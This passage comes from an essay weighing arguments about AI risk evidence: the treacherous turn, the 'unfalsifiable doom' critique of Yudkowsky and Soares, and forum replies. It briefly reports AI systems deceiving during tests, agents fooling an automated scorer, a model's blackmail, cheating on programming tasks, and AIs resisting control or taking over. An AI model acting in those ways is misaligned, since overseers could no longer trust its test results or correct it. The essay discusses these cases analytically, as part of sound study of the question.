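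He also suggests that Bostrom's warning is only a narrower version of David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. That seems unfair to Bostrom. Hume's doubt applies to everything we have learned from experience, while Bostrom gives a particular reason to distrust a particular kind of test. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. This gave people reason to distrust the official test but not all car testing, since researchers had helped to expose the trick by testing the cars on the road.

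How much we learn from a test depends on how often a hostile AI would pass it. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, and that a safe one would pass 95% of the time. If a hostile one would pass just as often, a pass leaves our estimate at 10%. If a hostile one would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers our estimate to about 2%. A pass doesn't raise the estimate in either case. So the possibility of a treacherous turn can stop a good result from being reassuring, but it is not evidence that the AI is hostile.

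Watson's engineers knew how it searched for answers and scored them, so they weren't relying only on how it behaved. With newer systems, deception during tests has already happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to fool an automated scorer, although investigators could read about it in the agents' own messages.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

People who build AI have also complained that those who warn of AI risk lack evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term aim is to automate all valuable work. They take the book's central thesis to be that current training methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours, and that these AIs, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect.

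They say the chapter arguing for this thesis has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words of stories about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual superintelligence, but they expect a theory about how training works to predict something about the systems we already have. They consider a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

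Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in their online supplement. They list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by one model and regular cheating on programming tasks by another, and say this is what we would expect if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are very human, and that most AI systems rarely do such things.

But when AIs behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as weak evidence, since developers have trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that one could discount anybody's good behavior in the same way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without a specific reason to suspect it.

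Yudkowsky and Soares should meet the same standard as a critic who treats a confused concept as evidence of safety. If bad behaviour supports their theory, its absence would have had to count against it. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing incidents like the six if the theory is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. Seeing them gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is modest support. Seeing none would have given a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which is much stronger evidence against the theory than the incidents are for it. If Yudkowsky and Soares would have explained away the absence of incidents too, they can't claim the ratio of 1.5 as support for their theory.

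The cookie example is less convincing. We dismiss the idea of poison because people have brought food to offices countless times and almost never poisoned anyone. We have no such record for superintelligent machines. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. This is good evidence about current systems, but weaker evidence about systems that could carry out such a plot. To call the danger implausible, they also need a low starting credence, which they have to defend like any other critic.

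The claim in the book's title is falsifiable in principle, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence and people survived. But the test might kill everyone, leaving nobody to record the result. Being hard to test also doesn't make a claim less likely to be true. Before a Soviet probe photographed the far side of the Moon in 1959, nobody could check what was there. People had good reason to distrust anyone who claimed to know, but no reason to believe the opposite of what that person said.

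Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's methods to theology and complain that the two rarely define their concepts precisely. If they had concluded that AI is safe because the theory of doom is untestable, they would have made much the same mistake as the critics. But they also argue about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a liking for ice cream, a taste nobody would have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Developers use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's connections to improve its performance. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like a person's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

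They also doubt that humanity will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist some attempts to control them but can't take over the world. Microsoft is already in this position, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. During this period developers could find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the fixes would still have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Who is right depends partly on how similar a weaker AI's problems are to a stronger one's.

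### What readers replied

The essay by Barnett and colleagues also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader objected to its comparison with upbringing. He argued that the rule for adjusting a network's connections is simple enough to fit into DNA, and that developers don't gain fine control over the result just because the rule reaches every connection. They would also need to know which connections to change and how. This is a strong objection to the claim that developers can shape an AI precisely, but it doesn't show that they will fail, since parents also shape their children without understanding their brains.

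Another reader thought the question of whether AI preferences are alien was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be just as dangerous. Someone else pointed out that this is a different argument. It may be right, but it needs its own support.

A more general objection was that logical arguments are evidence too, and that it is "silly" to answer them by asking for data. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load nobody has ever put on it, but she uses measurements of the strength of steel to do so. An argument about future AI also needs premises about how training works, and logic alone can't establish those.

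In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. defends the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), saying that they make the argument look worse but no less relevant to reality. *The statement "IABIED" is true* separates three questions that reviewers often treat as one: whether the book's arguments are sound, whether everyone would in fact die, and whether its policy proposals are right. Rejecting the book's arguments doesn't settle the other two questions.

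Some readers instead distrusted Barnett and his colleagues because they run an AI company, and others replied that Yudkowsky and Soares also earn their living from their side of the argument. Barnett answered that he had formed his main views before he had any plan to start a company. A financial interest is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but it is very little evidence of what AI will do.

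### One standard for both sides

Both accusations are about a missing premise. A critic who finds "intelligence" confused could supply one by arguing that a field this confused is unlikely to build anything dangerous soon. Someone who relies on the orthogonality thesis could argue that training usually fails to produce the goals that developers want. Both premises are empirical, and the accusation no longer applies to someone who states the premise and supports it.

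But a result about concepts helps those who warn of AI risk more than it helps their critics. Showing that a catastrophe is possible removes an objection, since it has to be possible before it can be likely. Showing that a concept is confused doesn't remove the danger, because something can do harm even when people don't understand it clearly, as smallpox killed people who had no clear concept of disease. The orthogonality thesis is therefore a proper part of the case for AI risk, although it can't make the case alone.

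How much evidence each side needs also depends on how confident its claims are. The claim that AI poses a risk worth reducing requires only a modest probability of catastrophe, and even Müller and Cannon think the question deserves investigation. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further when they say that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, and the orthogonality thesis does not support that much confidence. But people who dismiss the danger can be just as confident. In the discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a reader put the chance that a single person or AI will have more power than everyone else combined within ten years at less than 0.001%. He called this figure "just a guess", though he endorsed it.

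Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of something different from the Philosopher's Fallacy. They say the book lacks evidence, whereas someone who commits the fallacy mistakes something else for evidence. A person can forecast with very little evidence and know that he is guessing. So even if Barnett and colleagues are right about everything the book lacks, Yudkowsky and Soares might not have made the mistake that people attribute to the critics.
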